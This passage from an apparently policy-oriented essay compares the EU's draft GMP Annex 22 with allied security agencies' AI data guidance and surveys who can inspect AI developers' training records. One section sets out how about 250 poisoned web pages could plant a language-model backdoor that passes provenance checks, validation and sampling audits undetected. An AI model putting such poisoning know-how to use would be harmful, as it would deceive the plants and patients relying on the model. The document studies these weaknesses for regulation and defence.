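The regulators received about 1,300 comments on Annex 22, according to EMA (2026), the notes of a February meeting with industry. Trade associations at the meeting wanted permission to use language models even in critical work, as long as plants managed the risks. The regulators said they were there to listen and had no position yet. They also warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible, because so much depends on context.

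Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that Annex 11 drew even more comments, about 2,900. ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, argued in its *Submission of comments on Annex 11 Computerised Systems* that the text should focus on the business process a plant is automating rather than on the software's functional requirements.

In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, O'Connell (2026) told Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the European Medicines Agency's group of manufacturing inspectors, that most of the comments on Annex 22 asked for a section on training data and bias. Cuddy replied that many of the ideas fit under familiar principles such as data integrity and validation, and that the drafters were still considering what to do. On language models, he said the drafters would consider judging a model by its effect on patients and products instead of by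 whether it is deterministic.

The agency held a workshop on these questions on June 30 and July 1, 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists what the agency asked the experts, including whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. The agency also asked whether Annex 22 needs to cover tampering and unauthorised access, or whether Annex 11 already covers them adequately.

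EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) scheduled cybersecurity last, at 5 p.m., and gave it and outsourcing 25 minutes together, compared with 75 minutes for validation. The drafters are evidently aware of the tampering question, but it doesn't seem to be a high priority for them.

### Still a draft in late 2026

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on November 4, 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors had planned to give the Commission final texts of Chapter 4 and Annex 22 by the end of 2026. By June, the expected publication date for Annex 22 had slipped to early 2027 (EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026)). Annex 11 seems to be further behind. By April, the drafters had finished reviewing the comments on Chapter 4 and Annex 22 but had only sorted those on Annex 11.

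The consultation has reopened the question of language models, but the regulators don't appear to have published any new wording. Plants still work under the 2011 versions of Chapter 4 and Annex 11.

### The security agencies' advice

The NSA published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with co-authors including the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and power grid operators, but some of the advice is for companies that build large models.

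Much of the 2025 guidance would be familiar to a drug inspector. Under the guidance, an organisation checks a dataset as well as it can before taking it in, then signs it. It keeps the data in a signed, append-only database with a record of where each item came from. Anyone who permanently crops an image adds the new version as a separate entry and signs the change personally. When a training run opens the database, software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation stops the run and audits the whole database.

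The agencies also recommend trusted infrastructure, which means processing data in secure enclaves on a network that doesn't trust users or machines just because they are already inside it. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that other programs can't read or alter.

The agencies suggest asking other companies that supply data or models for a formal certificate that these are free from known compromised data. The word "known" removes much of the certificate's value, because a supplier that never checked for poisoned data could sign it honestly.

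### Advice on poisoned data

Annex 22 doesn't mention data poisoning, while the security agencies discuss it at length. They suggest using software to find statistically unusual items and filtering the data before every round of training. They also suggest having several models vote on each answer, since poisoned data may have reached only some of them, though voting won't help if all the models learned from the same web crawl.

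Another suggestion is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Later tests by Souly and colleagues weaken the case for this, because the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly depended on the amount of clean text. Clean text added afterwards may still weaken a backdoor, but a developer shouldn't rely on a large dataset for protection.

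The agencies also say an abrupt change in performance is more likely to be an attack than drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. This rule may help detect crude sabotage, but not a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

The NSA and its partners acknowledge that crawled web data has no approved original from which to compute a hash, because no trusted person has reviewed the pages. They suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would work less well for text, because a lot of useful writing appears on only one site, and an attacker can post the same page on several.

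The agencies think an organisation that can't check crawled data properly shouldn't use it until a better system of trust exists. Developers of large language models haven't taken this advice, and probably couldn't have built their models if they had. The agencies call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and say it is impractical to prescribe exact methods. They write that developers should ideally publish evidence that their filters work, such as test results.

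As of late 2026, the agencies don't appear to have issued a second version of their guidance. NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025, but that is voluntary too.

### One poisoned page under both sets of rules

Suppose an attacker publishes 250 web pages designed to plant a backdoor in a language model. A crawler collects one of them. The developer hashes the page, signs the hash, and correctly logs the address and the time.

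The page would pass every check that the security agencies recommend for records. Only the content filtering they recommend could stop it, provided the developer's filter is good enough to catch it. The provenance records would help only after somebody discovered the backdoor.

The draft of Annex 22 would bar a drug plant from using the finished model for critical work because it is a language model. That would protect patients even if nobody noticed the page. If regulators relax the ban, as industry wants, the plant would test the model on data the developers had never seen. That data almost certainly wouldn't contain the trigger, so the model would pass. Change control would correctly show that nobody had altered the model since its approval. Monitoring might reveal the backdoor, but only after somebody had used it.

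| | Annex 22 (draft) | Security agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind anyone? | Not yet. Once final, it will guide how inspectors apply binding EU law | No |
| Does anyone inspect? | Yes, national drug inspectors | No |
| Whom does it guard against? | Mainly staff who are careless or want a pass | Outside attackers and insiders |
| What about authentic but harmful data? | No specific rule, only testing and monitoring | Filter it as well as possible, or don't use crawled data |

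IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) points out that EU legislation sets the binding duties and that the GMP guide, which Annex 22 will be part of, only interprets them. But a plant that ignores the guide will have to convince an inspector that it meets the law in some other way.

### Who can inspect a frontier developer's training records

Annex 22 could affect a company like OpenAI only indirectly. A drug plant would have to review the documentation on a model's training and testing even if it bought the model from a supplier. A large AI developer might refuse to provide that documentation. At the workshop, the European Medicines Agency asked how plants could still audit suppliers independently when the AI runs in the cloud.

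China probably has the clearest legal power of inspection. Under rules in force since August 2023, the authorities can inspect companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. These companies must explain the source, size and type of their training data and give the inspectors technical help. A related standard calls for developers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and 96% must pass. The authorities are mainly looking for banned content, and a sample this small would be nearly useless for finding a backdoor. If 250 of 100 billion documents are poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 has about a one in 100,000 chance of including any of them.

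The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand any information it needs to judge whether they comply, including their technical documentation, which has to cover where the training data came from and how the developer filtered it. If that isn't enough, it can have outside experts evaluate the model and can request access to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

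An outsider can therefore get a lot of information about a model's training data, but is less certain to get the data itself or the logs of a training run. The Act explicitly gives authorities access to the datasets behind high-risk systems. Its provisions on general-purpose models contain no such clause and don't mention surprise visits, though the Commission could argue that a particular log is information it needs.

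The United States has no federal law of this kind. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents but doesn't set up inspections. An attorney general who suspects a specific violation can subpoena records, which is closer to a for-cause inspection than to a routine one.

Private litigants may have seen more training data than American regulators have. In a copyright lawsuit, lawyers for the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI set up for them. They told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results from one of the machines, apparently by accident. OpenAI disputed their account. The lawyers were looking for their clients' articles, and a court is unlikely to grant similar access to someone who only wants to check whether a model has a backdoor.

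Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calling for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (December 2026).

A bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was milder. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence, and would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

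Evaluators inside a lab could do things that outsiders cannot, such as planting their own documents in the data to see whether the filter removes them. They would need the right to open the raw data and logs without going through the training team, and someone outside the company to report to. They would also have to use that access, which FDA's early inspectors at Able did not do.
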